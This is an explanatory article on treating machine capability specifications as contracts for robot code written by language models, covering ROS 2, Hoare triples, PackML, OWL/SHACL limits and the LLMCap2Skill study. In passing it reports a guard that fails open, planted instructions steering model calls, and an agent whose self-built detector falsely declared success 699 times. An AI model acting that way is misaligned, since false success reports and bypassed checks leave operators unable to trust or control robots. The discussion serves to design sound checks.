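# Capability specifications as contracts for robot code written by language models

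## How generated code reaches a robot, and what a contract adds

A capability specification is a machine-readable description of the functions a machine offers, their limits and preconditions, and the order of states they go through. Automation engineers use these specifications to plan production and to connect equipment from different vendors. Now that language models can write the programs that move robots, a specification can also serve as a contract, a set of conditions that generated code must meet before it runs. *Capability-Driven Skill Generation with LLMs* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) applies specifications in this way to skills, the executable programs that carry out a capability.

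### From a sentence to a motor command

Many robots run on a framework called Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2). *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot's software as a network of nodes, which are programs such as a camera driver, a motion planner or an arm controller that exchange messages of a declared type. The ROS 2 documentation's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* describes three kinds of channel between nodes. A topic carries a continuous one-way stream, such as sensor readings. A service answers a short request, such as a query about the robot's configuration. An action handles a task that takes time, such as moving the robot to a position. The client sends a goal, receives feedback during the task and a result at the end, and can cancel the task, which topics and services don't allow.

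In *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent handles typed requests such as "put the block in the bowl" with very little help. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing files, running commands and reading the results. This one gets a terminal on the robot's computer, the ROS 2 documentation and a few starter scripts. It saves a camera image and a depth image from the robot's topics, then writes a short program that computes the block's position from the depth values. It writes a second program that sends trajectory, velocity or gripper requests to the robot's controllers, which produce the motion. The agent then takes a new picture to check whether the block moved.

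In the last step, a controller outside the model's code moves the robot. On the real arms in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent's program only names a target pose for the gripper. The controller works out the joint angles that reach this pose, plans a path within workspace and motion limits, and follows it using feedback from the motors. The model's code therefore affects the motion only through the messages it sends. The message type defines the form of a command, such as the numbers that make up a velocity, but not which values are safe for a particular robot in its current situation.

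The practice dates from *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which gave a code-writing model a few example commands with matching Python and asked it to continue the pattern. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model wrote a loop that commands a sideways velocity of 0.1 until the object detector detects an apple. Told to do it again "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", it reversed the velocity's sign and doubled the speed to 0.2, although the command contained no figure. Liang and colleagues listed among the method's limits that they could not tell in advance whether a response would be correct.

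According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), general-purpose coding agents, built to repair software, entered robotics in 2026. Their results vary widely with the task. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, OpenRUA succeeded in 99.0% of trials on a benchmark of seven arm tasks and in 28.1% on multi-step kitchen tasks, all in simulation and with the clock stopped while the agent reasoned. On physical arms, Jia and colleagues' agent flipped dice correctly in ten of ten trials and folded a towel with both arms at once in three of five. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight agents on 456 simulated tasks chosen for difficulty. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% when it had access only to the robot's sensors. It solved 23 of 54 tasks when the simulation paused while it reasoned, and 17 of the same 54 when the simulation kept running.

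### What a contract states

Chu and colleagues also examined 413 episodes in which their agent failed, and several of the errors broke conditions that somebody could have written down. One error was releasing an object before the arm had arrived, which a precondition on opening the gripper ("the arm is at its target") would rule out. Another was choosing joint angles that sent the hand below the table, which breaks an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment. In 14 drawer episodes, the agent pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the benchmark required more than 140, a postcondition missing from the instruction.

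Tony Hoare introduced a notation for such conditions in 1969, the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

If condition P holds before program C runs, and C ends, then condition Q holds afterwards. If C is the routine for a drilling skill with depth d, for example, P might be that the workpiece is clamped, the spindle is turning and d is between 0 and 20 millimetres. Q might be that the hole has depth d, to within a tenth of a millimetre, and the bit is clear of the workpiece. Bertrand Meyer developed this idea into design by contract, a programming method in which the caller must establish P and the routine must then deliver Q. When something goes wrong, the violated condition shows which side is at fault.

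Triples can also be joined. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} holds for the two programs run in sequence. This rule can combine guarantees about individual skills into a guarantee about a whole plan. For example, clamping ends with the workpiece fixed, which drilling needs as its starting condition.

The triple gives no guarantee for a run that starts with P false or for a loop that never ends. It also does not constrain what happens between start and finish, so a drill that cuts through the clamp but still leaves a hole of the right depth satisfies Q. Contracts for robots therefore add invariants and rules about the order in which capabilities may run.

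Conventional software can rely on a triple for a long time once it is established, because the text of C stays the same. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where C is a call to a language model, written as C = M(π(x)), where π turns the program's current state x into a prompt and M is the model. The behaviour of M varies from run to run, and text in its input can steer it, including instructions planted by an attacker. In the paper's analysis, the postcondition Q never holds by construction, but only where the surrounding program checks it.

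When a model writes robot code, its answer is itself a program with its own P and Q, so the postcondition of the model call becomes "the returned text is a program that satisfies its contract". A check passed by one generated program is no evidence about the next. One way to avoid this problem is to freeze the code before using it. Li and colleagues report that the CaP Team let an agent develop programs on two real arms and then froze them; the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials with no model involved. But freezing rules out repair during the task, which can help a lot. In another experiment from the survey, Naouali and colleagues had a model rewrite its control function at intervals during each simulated episode, and success rose from 3.5% to 35.1%. Such a system has to apply its contract to every new version.

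Changing the model can also greatly change how many actions the checks must block, even when the rules and the robot stay the same. *ROSClaw* (2026) compared four models on three types of robot behind one fixed interface, and found that the rate at which they proposed actions outside the permitted policy differed by a factor of up to 4.8.

### Three strengths of enforcement

Written rules can differ in how firmly they hold, and Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths according to who or what can break the rule.

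If a rule appears only in the prompt, nothing checks that the model follows it. OpenRUA's workspace includes a configuration file with the robot's joint limits, but the file does not enforce them by itself. The model has to read the limits and write code that respects them. A prompt-only rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows conflicting text instead, and coding agents have hit obstacles they were instructed to avoid.

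Ordinary software enforces a code-checked rule by testing the model's output and rejecting or repairing violations, so the rule fails only if the check is faulty. *Code as Policies* already checked each generated program before running it, to ensure that it contained no import statements, no names beginning with two underscores and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code.

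The strongest form is what Weng and colleagues call capability-bound, meaning that the program lacks the means to break the rule. ("Capability" here means the ability to do something, not a capability specification.) For example, ROS 2 access control policies define who may communicate about what. If the policy denies a node access to the topic that drives the wheels, no code inside that node can move the wheels through that topic. Weng and colleagues hold that a rule of this kind does not fail at all, but this assumes that the engineer configured the policy correctly and closed every other route to the same motor. A node with permission to send velocities can also send any velocity, so enforcing a speed limit still requires checking the value.

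Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. For each call, they derived the rules it should satisfy from a description that left out the existing checks, then compared those rules with the ones the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the steps. Code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the places, but only 5.3% satisfied every rule they needed. A quarter of the rules that required the strongest form of enforcement had it. These percentages do not transfer to robots, because the programs in the sample are mostly coding, research and personal assistants. However, developers tended to check whether a reply had the right form much more than whether its content was admissible, and that pattern could apply to robots too.

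One of their cases is Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google with an optional guard that asks a model whether a proposed operation complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the answer is empty or unreadable, the guard returns "allow", which engineers call failing open. Five of its six exits approve the operation. A command gate is software that approves or blocks each command before it reaches the robot. If it failed open, it would let commands through whenever its check failed.

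### Two errors, and two moments to check

A guard that fails open lets through whatever it cannot assess, which can include a program or command that breaks the rule. This error is a false acceptance. A guard that fails closed avoids it by blocking whatever it cannot assess, but this leads to false rejections, in which acceptable programs or commands are blocked. Any check can make both errors, and a figure for one means little without the other, since a guard that blocks everything has no false acceptances.

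The early check in *Code as Policies* would be unreliable as a test of physical safety. It would pass a command to drive at 50 metres per second, because that line contains no forbidden word, but reject a harmless program that imports Python's `math` module to compute an angle.

The share of a check's rejections that are mistaken depends on how common unsafe programs are. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 generated programs exceed a safety limit, and that a check catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The check misses four unsafe programs and rejects 84 programs, 48 of which were safe. An operator who sees that more than half of the rejections are mistaken may well start to override them.

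Both errors measurably hurt performance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues review, studied monitors that interrupt a learned robot policy when it seems to be failing. Even a monitor that caught every failure instantly helped only if its false alarm rate stayed below 2% to 3%, because beyond that the harm from needless resets outweighed the benefit. A real monitor with a 7.25% rate did worse than no monitor at all. For false acceptance, Li and colleagues cite an agent that built its own success detector from sixteen episodes. The detector declared success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. Each declaration also ended the attempt, and the agent stored it in memory as fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with an identical setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

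The timing of a check limits what it can do. A check that runs before the program starts can reject it while the robot is still stationary. This matters more on a robot than in most software because, as *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) notes, neither an error nor an edit to the code undoes actions the robot has already completed. Such a check can also examine branches that a given run would never take. But it has no sensor readings, so it cannot determine whether the loop that drives sideways until an apple appears will stop after ten centimetres or continue to the edge of the table.

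A check that runs alongside the program has those readings and can stop the robot at the edge. But it covers only the path the program actually takes, and it must produce a result in time. Cancelling an action can also leave an arm in mid-air with a part in its gripper, and the next program must start from there. In *EmbodiedEvo*, an agent submits several programs in one session, and the robot's state, the variables and the function definitions persist between them. The fifth program's precondition therefore applies to the scene the first four left, and a check that assumes the original layout can approve code for a table that has since changed.

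## What a capability specification contains

Checks like these need conditions that a computer can evaluate. Manufacturing engineers began to standardise such conditions before language models wrote robot code, but they used "capability", "skill" and "task" in conflicting senses. A working group of Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of companies, research institutes and public bodies, therefore agreed on a reference model. Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A reference model for common understanding of capabilities and skills in manufacturing*.

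### Capabilities, constraints and skills

The model defines a capability as "an implementation-independent specification of a function in industrial production". An example is drilling a hole of a particular depth and diameter into certain materials. A skill carries out the function on a particular machine, so two drilling machines may run completely different software and still offer the same capability. (The model also defines services, which add prices, delivery dates and other commercial terms so that companies can trade capabilities.)

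Planning software can compare the capabilities that a production process requires with those that machines offer before anyone has chosen a machine. Separating the capability from the skill that implements it also suits generated code, because the capability description stays the same when a language model rewrites the skill.

Properties describe a capability in more detail, for example its maximum speed or the tolerance of its result. Constraints restrict how a machine may apply it. The standard *Capability Description* (Industrial Digital Twin Association, IDTA, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of constraint. It follows *Capabilities, Skills and Services CSS Model Extensions and Engineering Methodology* (Bock, Diedrich and colleagues, 2025), which refined the model. A property constraint limits the properties of one capability. A transition constraint links a capability to another one that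 must run before, during or after it. Either kind can be a precondition, an invariant or a postcondition. In the table below, the transition examples are IDTA's and the drilling values are illustrative.

| | Property constraint | Transition constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The workpiece is below 40 °C before drilling | Transport happens before tempering |
| Invariant | The spindle stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute | A lubricant supply runs during milling |
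| Postcondition | The finished hole is at most 15 mm deep | Clean-up follows the operation |

In IDTA's format, a transition constraint consists of the constrained capability, one other capability and a label for the timing. The labels can combine, which gives seven options, such as "before and after". All seven require the other capability to run, so a prohibition such as "never move the arm while the bit is in the workpiece" needs another form, perhaps a property constraint on the position of the bit. Read literally, "clamp before drilling" also allows a program that clamps the workpiece, releases it and then drills. The property precondition "the workpiece is clamped" rules out that program, but a checker can evaluate it only if it has or can derive the state of the clamp.

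A property constraint can be a basic value or a file in the Object Constraint Language, a notation for logical conditions on data. It can also refer to an operation that software calls to test the condition, or use a custom element whose meaning IDTA leaves open. The operation is unavailable when companies exchange the description as a file, because a file cannot run it. A checker can enforce a custom element only if somebody has written code for it.

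Limits also often depend on context. For example, a drill might be limited to 15 mm in steel and 40 mm in aluminium. IDTA lets the engineer write a separate capability description for each material, put several sets of properties in one capability, or add a constraint that ties depth to material. With any of these options, a checker that reads only the largest depth in the description would accept a 40 mm hole in steel.

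A skill needs an interface and a state machine. Other software uses the interface to set the skill's parameters, read its state and trigger state changes. Every parameter refers to a property, which may be one the capability constrains, such as drilling depth, or one that matters only during execution, such as how quickly the bit retracts. A contract taken from the capability alone sets no limit on execution-only parameters.

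Köcher and colleagues sketch such an interface in OPC UA, a communication standard common in industrial control. It contains a mandatory link to the capability, the state machine and the parameters, plus two optional tests. A feasibility check determines in advance whether the skill could run with the intended parameter values. A precondition check runs shortly before the start and determines whether, for example, the required tool is available. Because both tests are optional, a skill is not guaranteed to reject a bad call. In the IDTA standard, a capability can point to the skill that implements it, but a general format for describing skills "has yet to be developed".

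Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Fay (2022) adapted the factory model to drones, ground vehicles and boats in *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots*. One of their examples is a drone that can fly up to 100 metres above ground. Industrial standards already named operations such as drilling, but no equivalent existed for mobile robots, so the team had to create its own classes for functions such as grasping an object.

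### The states of PackML

The reference model requires a state machine without prescribing a particular one. Skills often use PackML, which began in the packaging industry and now runs on many kinds of production equipment. The OPC Foundation publishes a version for OPC UA, with 17 basic states on three nested levels. A normal run looks like this:

Stopped → Resetting → Idle → Starting → Execute → Completing → Complete

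Most of these states belong to the innermost level, the OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*. After a Reset command, the machine clears remaining errors in Resetting, where no hazardous motion should happen, and then waits in Idle. A Start command takes it to Starting, where a drill might bring its spindle up to speed. It then moves to Execute automatically and does its work. In Completing, the machine shuts the process down, and it then stays in Complete until the next Reset.

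If the machine has to pause for an internal reason, such as low material, it goes through Holding to Held. If the cause is elsewhere on the production line, such as a blockage downstream, it goes through Suspending to Suspended, and typically resumes without an operator once the blockage clears.

The middle level, the OPC Foundation's *6.3.7 PackMLMachineStateMachineType*, adds Stopping, which brings the machine to a controlled stop, and Stopped, in which it has power but stands still. Aborting and Aborted are on the outermost level, the OPC Foundation's *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType*. An Abort command or a machine fault can trigger Aborting at any time, which brings the machine to a rapid safe stop. The machine can leave Aborted only after somebody has corrected the fault and it has received an explicit Clear command, which takes it through Clearing back to Stopped. The emergency stop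 does not depend on this logic, because a safety system trips the machine and also sends a signal that starts Aborting.

These rules determine which commands a generated program can usefully send in each state. Start has a defined effect in Idle but none in Held, where the program has to send Unhold instead. Two machines with PackML interfaces can still behave differently. In the OPC UA version, Hold also works in Starting and four other states, although the 2015 report on which that version is based defines no Hold transition from them. The available states also depend on the machine's mode, and maintenance mode has neither Suspended nor Complete. A contract therefore has to name the version and mode its permitted states refer to. It also needs separate limits on values, since a drill can pass through every state correctly and still make a hole three times too deep.

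### Writing a limit in OWL and SHACL

One way to write down a capability is the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for describing classes and relations so that a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from them. Köcher and colleagues give this expression for drilling to a maximum depth of 15 mm:

`Drilling and (depth some integer[<=15])`

In logical notation, it describes every x for which

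Drilling(x) ∧ ∃v (depth(x, v) ∧ v ∈ ℤ ∧ v ≤ 15)

The word "some" means "at least one", so an operation belongs to the class if it is a drilling operation and has at least one depth value that is a whole number no greater than 15. It can also have a second depth value of 40. A depth of −3 meets the condition, but 12.5 does not because it is not a whole number. The unit is specified in another part of the ontology.

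An engineer can exclude the 40 by declaring depth a functional property in OWL, which means that an operation has at most one depth. Replacing "some" with "only" also excludes it, because every depth value must then be a whole number no greater than 15. But an operation with no depth satisfies "only", since it has no value that breaks the rule.

With "some", a missing depth causes no error either, because OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a fact absent from the data is unknown, not false. Suppose the data declares that job 7 belongs to the class above but gives no depth. The class requires one, so the reasoner infers that job 7 has an unrecorded depth of 15 or less. This is sensible when software combines incomplete catalogues from several suppliers, but as a test of generated code it would accept a call that leaves out the depth. If the data gives job 7 a depth of 40, the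 reasoner finds a contradiction only if depth is functional, meaning that a job can have at most one depth. Otherwise it infers that job 7 also has another depth, of 15 or less.

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a related standard, tests the data as it stands. A SHACL rule for the drill could look like this:

```
ex:DrillingShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Drilling ;
  sh:property [
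    sh:path ex:depth ;
    sh:datatype xsd:integer ;
    sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:minExclusive 0 ; sh:maxInclusive 15
  ] .
```

A call with no depth now violates the rule, because `minCount` requires at least one value. Depths of 40 and −3 also fail. Without `minCount`, SHACL would check the limits only against the values present, so a call with no depth would pass.

Köcher and colleagues mention SHACL as a way to validate data, but their worked example uses OWL to match machines to jobs. The reasoner tests whether anything could belong to both the offered class and the required class. Gaps in the ontology can therefore produce false matches. A drill with a 15 mm depth limit matches a request for a 20 mm deep hole unless the ontology declares depth functional, because one operation could otherwise have both depths. The drill can also match a milling job if the ontology does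 not declare that no operation can be both drilling and milling. Köcher and colleagues call such declarations closure axioms and assume that they are easy to supply in a factory. It is still unclear how well the method works with complex descriptions and large sets of properties.

Matching is also a weaker test than a contract, because it requires only some overlap between what the job needs and what the machine offers. A machine that makes holes up to 15 mm deep matches a job with holes up to 30 mm deep, because both ranges include a 10 mm hole. A contract requires everything the program might do to be within the machine's limits, so code generated for this machine must not be able to command a depth over 15 mm.

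### A contract for moving forward

The contract below is an invented example for a wheeled robot. It describes a skill that takes a distance d in metres and a time t in seconds as inputs.

| Part of the contract | Condition |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | d > 0, t > 0, and the path ahead is clear over the distance d |
| Invariant | The speed is at most 1.0 m/s |
| Postcondition | The distance travelled is within 0.05 m of d |
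| Permitted states | The skill starts only from Idle and drives only in Execute; in Suspending, Holding, Stopping and Aborting it may only brake |

A checker can test d and t as soon as it knows their values. A call with d = 3 and t = 2 needs an average speed of 1.5 m/s and fails at once. But an average below 1.0 is no guarantee, because the robot has to accelerate and brake. If it does both at a constant rate a and travels at speed v in between, the journey takes

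t = d/v + v/a

With a speed limit of v = 1.0 m/s and an acceleration of a = 2 m/s², a robot that starts and stops at rest needs 2.5 seconds to travel two metres. A call with d = 2 m and t = 2.2 s has an average speed of only 0.91 m/s, but the robot would have to reach about 1.28 m/s to arrive on time. The checker can reject this call in advance only if the specification also includes the robot's acceleration. Otherwise, only a measurement during the run can reveal the violation.

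If an obstacle enters the path after the robot starts, the cause is external, so by PackML's logic the robot should suspend. It would then typically drive on by itself once the obstacle has gone. An engineer who wants a person to confirm first could send the robot to Held instead and let it leave that state only on an operator's Unhold command.

The postcondition also needs a measurement, preferably from something other than the wheels, because wheels spinning on a wet floor can register two metres of travel when the robot hasn't moved.

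### The dispute over formal models

Formalising even a short contract like this takes work, and building an ontology for a whole machine takes far more. CaSkade's *capability engineering*, which documents one ontology-based method, calls manual modelling "very complex". Its example is a vehicle that transports a product. The current position belongs to the input product, the target position to a separate piece of input information, and the updated position to the output product. *Methods to Describe, Assign and Derive Capabilities* (2024) cites a literature review in which inconsistent models and differing levels of abstraction were the most common challenges. Ready-made vocabularies would help, but according to IDTA they are not yet widely available for industrial use.

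Köcher, the reference model's lead author, has also worked on an alternative to formal models. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff replaced them with ordinary functions and comments in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (June 2025). They gave a language model access to these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. Under MCP, a program called a server describes its functions so that a model can find and call them while it works.

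In this design, the function's declaration and comments replace the capability description. The arguments and return values are the properties, and the function body is the skill. The underlying state machine is unchanged. A drilling function might look like this, with a diameter limit that the paper gives as an example:

```python
def drill(diameter, speed):
    """Drill a hole. Diameter in mm, speed in rpm.
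    May only be used after clamp."""
    assert diameter <= 50
    start_drilling_skill(diameter, speed)
```

The assertion stops the function when the diameter is too large, without relying on the language model. (Python skips assertions when run with the optimisation option, so an explicit error is safer.) The rule about clamping is only text. Vieira da Silva and colleagues argue that one capability alone cannot check a rule about several, so the language model must interpret it. Weng and colleagues would call the diameter limit code-checked and the clamping rule prompt-only.

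The team tried the design on a laboratory-scale manufacturing system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model and three tools. One tool looked up a spindle speed for a given material and drill diameter, another started the drill through OPC UA, and the third used ROS 2 to send a mobile robot to carry workpieces between stations. The model called these tools directly and did not write a program.

In the standard scenario, the first of four, a user specified a workpiece to drill and take to an assembly station, and the model looked up the speed, drilled and called the robot in the right order. When the workpiece started at a different station, the model added a transport step before drilling. When the user named a diameter that was missing from the speed table, the lookup returned an error and the model asked for a supported size. When the user wrote "stainless steel" and the table had only "stainless",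 the model worked out the likely entry and tried again.

All four scenarios succeeded, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs, and no scenario tested a forbidden order. The model chose its sequences from what the task needed, such as getting a speed before drilling. In both error cases, the lookup code found the problem and the model only had to recover. The study is therefore decent evidence that a model can respond sensibly to a clear error message, but it doesn't show that the model obeys a written ordering rule when a user's request conflicts with that rule. The retry with "stainless" was also risky because the lookup accepts any material in its table, so a wrong guess would have passed the check and returned a speed for the wrong metal.

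The strongest argument for this approach is that it saves effort. An engineer can add a machine by writing and documenting a function, without training in ontologies, and the language model can accept wording that a strict comparison would reject. Vieira da Silva and colleagues suggest that explicit models may become less necessary, though they describe reliability and robustness as open challenges.

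However, a program can check a formal ordering rule against a complete plan before anything moves, and it gets the same result each time. This advantage grows when the model writes code, because a comment can influence the model while it writes the program but has no effect once the program is running. Machine-readable descriptions can also be used to generate the code, as in the team's work on skill generation. Language models can draft the formal descriptions, which weakens the objection about effort, although somebody has to check the drafts.

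Ordering rules can also be implemented in code without an ontology. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory in which six machines surround a conveyor belt and assemble wooden blocks on plates. Language model agents called the machines' skills through MCP and OPC UA. Before each call to a model, ordinary software compared the state of the factory with the available tools and removed those that could not work at that moment. For example, the inspection tool was absent until a plate had entered the inspection machine, so an agent could not call it before then. The filter removes only whole tools, so it does not catch a wrong argument to a tool that is available.

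Köhle and colleagues ran nine tasks ten times each with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. A single agent with all the tools solved 93% of the runs, as did a group of agents that passed work directly to one another. A version with a central coordinator solved 87%. All three solved every run of the first five tasks, which covered ordinary production. When the team removed the description of the factory's state from the single agent's prompt, its success rate fell to 88%. They did not run the tasks without the tool filter, so its contribution to these rates is unknown.

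Most of the failures came in three tasks with hidden faults. In one, a section of the conveyor reported moving a plate that had not moved. The coordinator found another route in all ten runs, the group without a coordinator in five, and the single agent in four. The tool filter could not prevent this fault because moving the plate was a permitted action at that point. A postcondition could have detected it, but only by checking the plate's position rather than the skill's report of success.

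## Generating skill code from a capability specification

An engineer who has formally described a capability still needs a skill that carries it out. CaSkade's *skill development* calls writing this skill the hardest part, because the program has to follow the PackML state machine, provide an interface and include its own ontology. In *Capability-Driven Skill Generation with LLMs*, Vieira da Silva and colleagues present LLMCap2Skill, a method that has a language model write the skill and treats the capability as a contract for the code. The team tested it on a simulated mobile robot and corrected errors in the generated programs by hand.

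### The framework around the code

The generated code runs inside pySkillUp, the subject of *A Python Framework for Robot Skill Development* (Vieira Da Silva, Kocher and colleagues, 2023). In this framework, a skill is an ordinary Python class with annotations, which are labels that begin with @. A simplified drilling skill might look like this:

```python
@skill(skill_interface=SkillInterface.REST)
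class DrillSkill(ROS2Skill):

    @skill_parameter(is_required=True)
    def get_depth(self) -> float:
        return self.depth

    @execute
    def drill(self) -> None:
        ...  # lower the bit to self.depth
```

pySkillUp uses these labels to create the state machine, the ontology and the interface, in this case a REST web interface. A person or a language model writes a method for each state that needs one, and the framework calls the method when the skill enters that state. The order of the PackML states therefore does not depend on a language model following instructions.

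pySkillUp derives the ontology from the program, so a parameter missing from the program is also missing from the new description. Because the two match, an engineer can find the omission only by comparing the new description with the original capability. Software could make this comparison, since both are machine-readable.

A conventional generator avoids the problem of missing inputs because it copies every input in a design model by a fixed rule. *Model-Based Engineering of CPPS Functions and Code Generation for Skills* (Köcher, Hayward and Fay, 2022) uses such a generator with SkillUp, the Java counterpart of pySkillUp. The generator takes a design model of a machine's functions and produces a class with every input, every output and an empty method for each state, and a developer then fills in the methods. LLMCap2Skill instead has the language model write the whole class, including the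 parts that a generator could have copied.

### From capability to program in three steps

In the first step, the user supplies the capability ontology, the programming language, the name of the framework that controls the robot, and a form that describes the skill. The form offers a list of interface types and a text field for each PackML state. Only the field for Execute is mandatory. A capability specifies inputs and outputs but not how the robot gets from one to the other. A model can infer the behaviour of a simple skill such as "get position" from its name, but most skills need the text description.

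The second step documents the robot. A script starts a ROS 2 node on the robot's network and records every active topic, service and action, along with the fields of its messages. A language model then briefly describes each interface in a uniform format, stating which part of the robot it belongs to, which tasks it serves and what typically uses it. Optionally, the model also discards interfaces used only for debugging, logging and similar purposes. An engineer has to run this step only once per robot, but a sensor whose node is switched off when the script runs would be missing from the document.

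The third step selects interfaces and generates the code. An embedding model turns each interface description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and does the same with the capability's comment, a short description in ordinary language. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the capability's vector q and each interface's vector d:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

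A value close to 1 means the two texts have similar meanings. The prompt includes the full documentation of the four best matches, along with the capability, the user's text, an explanation of pySkillUp and three worked examples. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

For a skill that moves the robot forward, the search returned `cmd_vel` (which accepts speed commands), `odom` (which reports the robot's motion) and two interfaces for joint trajectories. The skill needed only the first two. The search query includes only the comment, not the parameters or the user's description of the behaviour. If the user's description mentions a laser scanner but the comment does not, the query omits the scanner.

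The parts of a finished skill therefore have different origins:

| Part of the skill | Origin |
|---|---|
| Parameters and outputs | The capability |
| Limits on values | The capability's constraints, or the user's text |
| Order of states | pySkillUp |
| Type of interface for calling the skill | The user's choice from a list |
| What the robot does in each state | The user's text |
| Topics, services and actions | The retrieved documents, the worked examples or the model's own knowledge |

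In the first row, the capability determines only the request in the prompt. The model receives the list of parameters as text, and the code it writes may not match them. Weng and colleagues would call this part of the contract prompt-only.

The user's text can also contain rules that belong in a contract. The capability "move forward" takes a distance and a travel time as inputs, and its outputs are the distance, time and speed. In the text for the Execute state, the team tells the model to calculate a speed and hold it for the given time. If this speed is above the maximum, the robot should drive at the maximum speed and take longer. With a limit of 1.0 m/s, a request for three metres in two seconds would lead to a three-second drive. The invented contract in the previous section rejects the same request. Either policy can be reasonable, but a planner that relies on the robot arriving after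 two seconds must take the policy into account, and here the policy is in a text field that the planner would not normally read.

Under the same text, the robot stops when the time is up, not when it has covered the distance, so a robot stuck against a kerb would stop on time without having travelled far enough. Because the capability has distance as both an input and an output, a postcondition could compare the two values.

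### Twelve programs on a simulated robot

Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested the method on a Neobotix MMO-700, a wheeled robot with an arm, in the simulator Gazebo. The documentation step discarded about 60 of the robot's interfaces as irrelevant to control and kept about 130. The team modelled nine capabilities and used three as the worked examples in the prompt, one for each common way of using ROS 2. "Get position" reads a topic, "set velocity" writes to one topic and reads another, and "navigate to point" uses an action. OpenAI's gpt-4o and o3-mini then wrote skills for the other six.

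The team checked each program's syntax, its annotations, its use of ROS 2 interfaces, whether it ran and whether the robot behaved as described. They also counted the lines they had to change to get the right behaviour:

| Skill | Lines of code, gpt-4o | Lines changed | Lines of code, o3-mini | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get nearest object | 59 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Move forward | 99 | 0 | 129 | 0 |
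| Rotate | 95 | 25 | 183 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 115 | 0 | 199 | 1 |
| Mapping | 98 | 45 | 149 | 35 |
| Move arm to point | 154 | 25 | 224 | 3 |

The changes total 95 lines for gpt-4o, about 15% of the length of its code, and 39 lines for o3-mini, about 4%. Six of the twelve programs needed no changes, but one of them, gpt-4o's collision avoidance, broke its contract because it lacked a required parameter. The team did not count this fault because the robot moved as it should. Five programs therefore had both the right structure and the right behaviour.

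The paper prints part of gpt-4o's program for moving forward. The excerpt leaves out lines around the speed limit, so readers cannot tell from it whether the limit works. The team rated the program's behaviour as correct.

These figures are weak evidence of what a current system would achieve. Both models are old, and unlike a coding agent, LLMCap2Skill returns its code to the user without running or repairing it. The results table also has only one program per skill and model, so it doesn't show how much the code varies between attempts. Newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes below. But if a program breaks a condition that the specification leaves out, checking the program against the specification will miss the fault, whichever model wrote the code.

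### What the specification could have caught

The missing parameter in gpt-4o's collision avoidance was the minimum distance to an obstacle. The capability lists it as an input so that the caller can decide how close the robot may come. The program instead used a fixed value of 0.5, which appears nowhere in the capability. If the unit is metres, a caller who wants the robot to stay 1.5 metres away from people cannot set that distance. A short script could have compared the names of the capability's inputs with the annotated parameters and rejected the program without running it. A test drive might well miss the fault, because the robot does stop in front of obstacles.

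In gpt-4o's rotation skill, the calculation of the target angle was wrong, and the team had to add a step that normalises the difference between two angles. Such a step is necessary because compass-style angles start again after a full turn. A robot that faces 170° and should face −170° has to turn by 20°, but plain subtraction gives −340°. The usual correction is

δ = ((θ_target − θ_current + 180) mod 360) − 180

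which gives 20 in this example. The capability has the desired angle as an input and the final angle as an output, and its description says that the robot turns until it reaches the desired orientation. A person can derive a postcondition from this, but a program needs the relation between the two values spelled out, with a tolerance. Even then, the choice of test matters. A turn from 0° to 90° never crosses the point where the numbering starts again, so faulty code could pass. A robot that turns 340° the long way round also ends up facing the right way, and only a limit on the turn or its duration would expose the detour.

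The other model, o3-mini, wrote a collision avoidance program that included the minimum distance as a parameter and correctly detected when an obstacle was too close, but lacked the line that triggers the change to the stopping state. The table counts this as one changed line, but the skill can't stop the robot without it, so the number of corrected lines is a poor measure of danger. The capability's description says that the robot stops if the distance falls below the minimum. PackML defines what happens in Stopping, but not that a nearby obstacle should lead there, so a check of the state machine alone would accept the program. To catch the error, somebody would first have to turn the description into a rule, such as "if the obstacle distance is below the minimum in Execute, the next state is Stopping". Software could then search the code for a path that breaks the rule, or a simulation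 could put an obstacle in the robot's way.

The mapping skill should drive the robot through an area and produce a map of it. The program from o3-mini followed a snake-like path, and gpt-4o's drove straight ahead and then turned by 90 degrees. In both cases the robot collided with obstacles. Vieira da Silva and colleagues think the user's text described the behaviour in too little detail. The search did not return the interface for detecting obstacles, and neither model used it. The capability has an area as its input and a map as its output, and its description does not mention obstacles, so even a perfect check against it would not have rejected either program for the collisions. To reject them, the contract would need an invariant on the distance to obstacles. It would make sense to write that invariant once for the whole robot, because it applies to every skill that drives, not just the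 collision avoidance skill.

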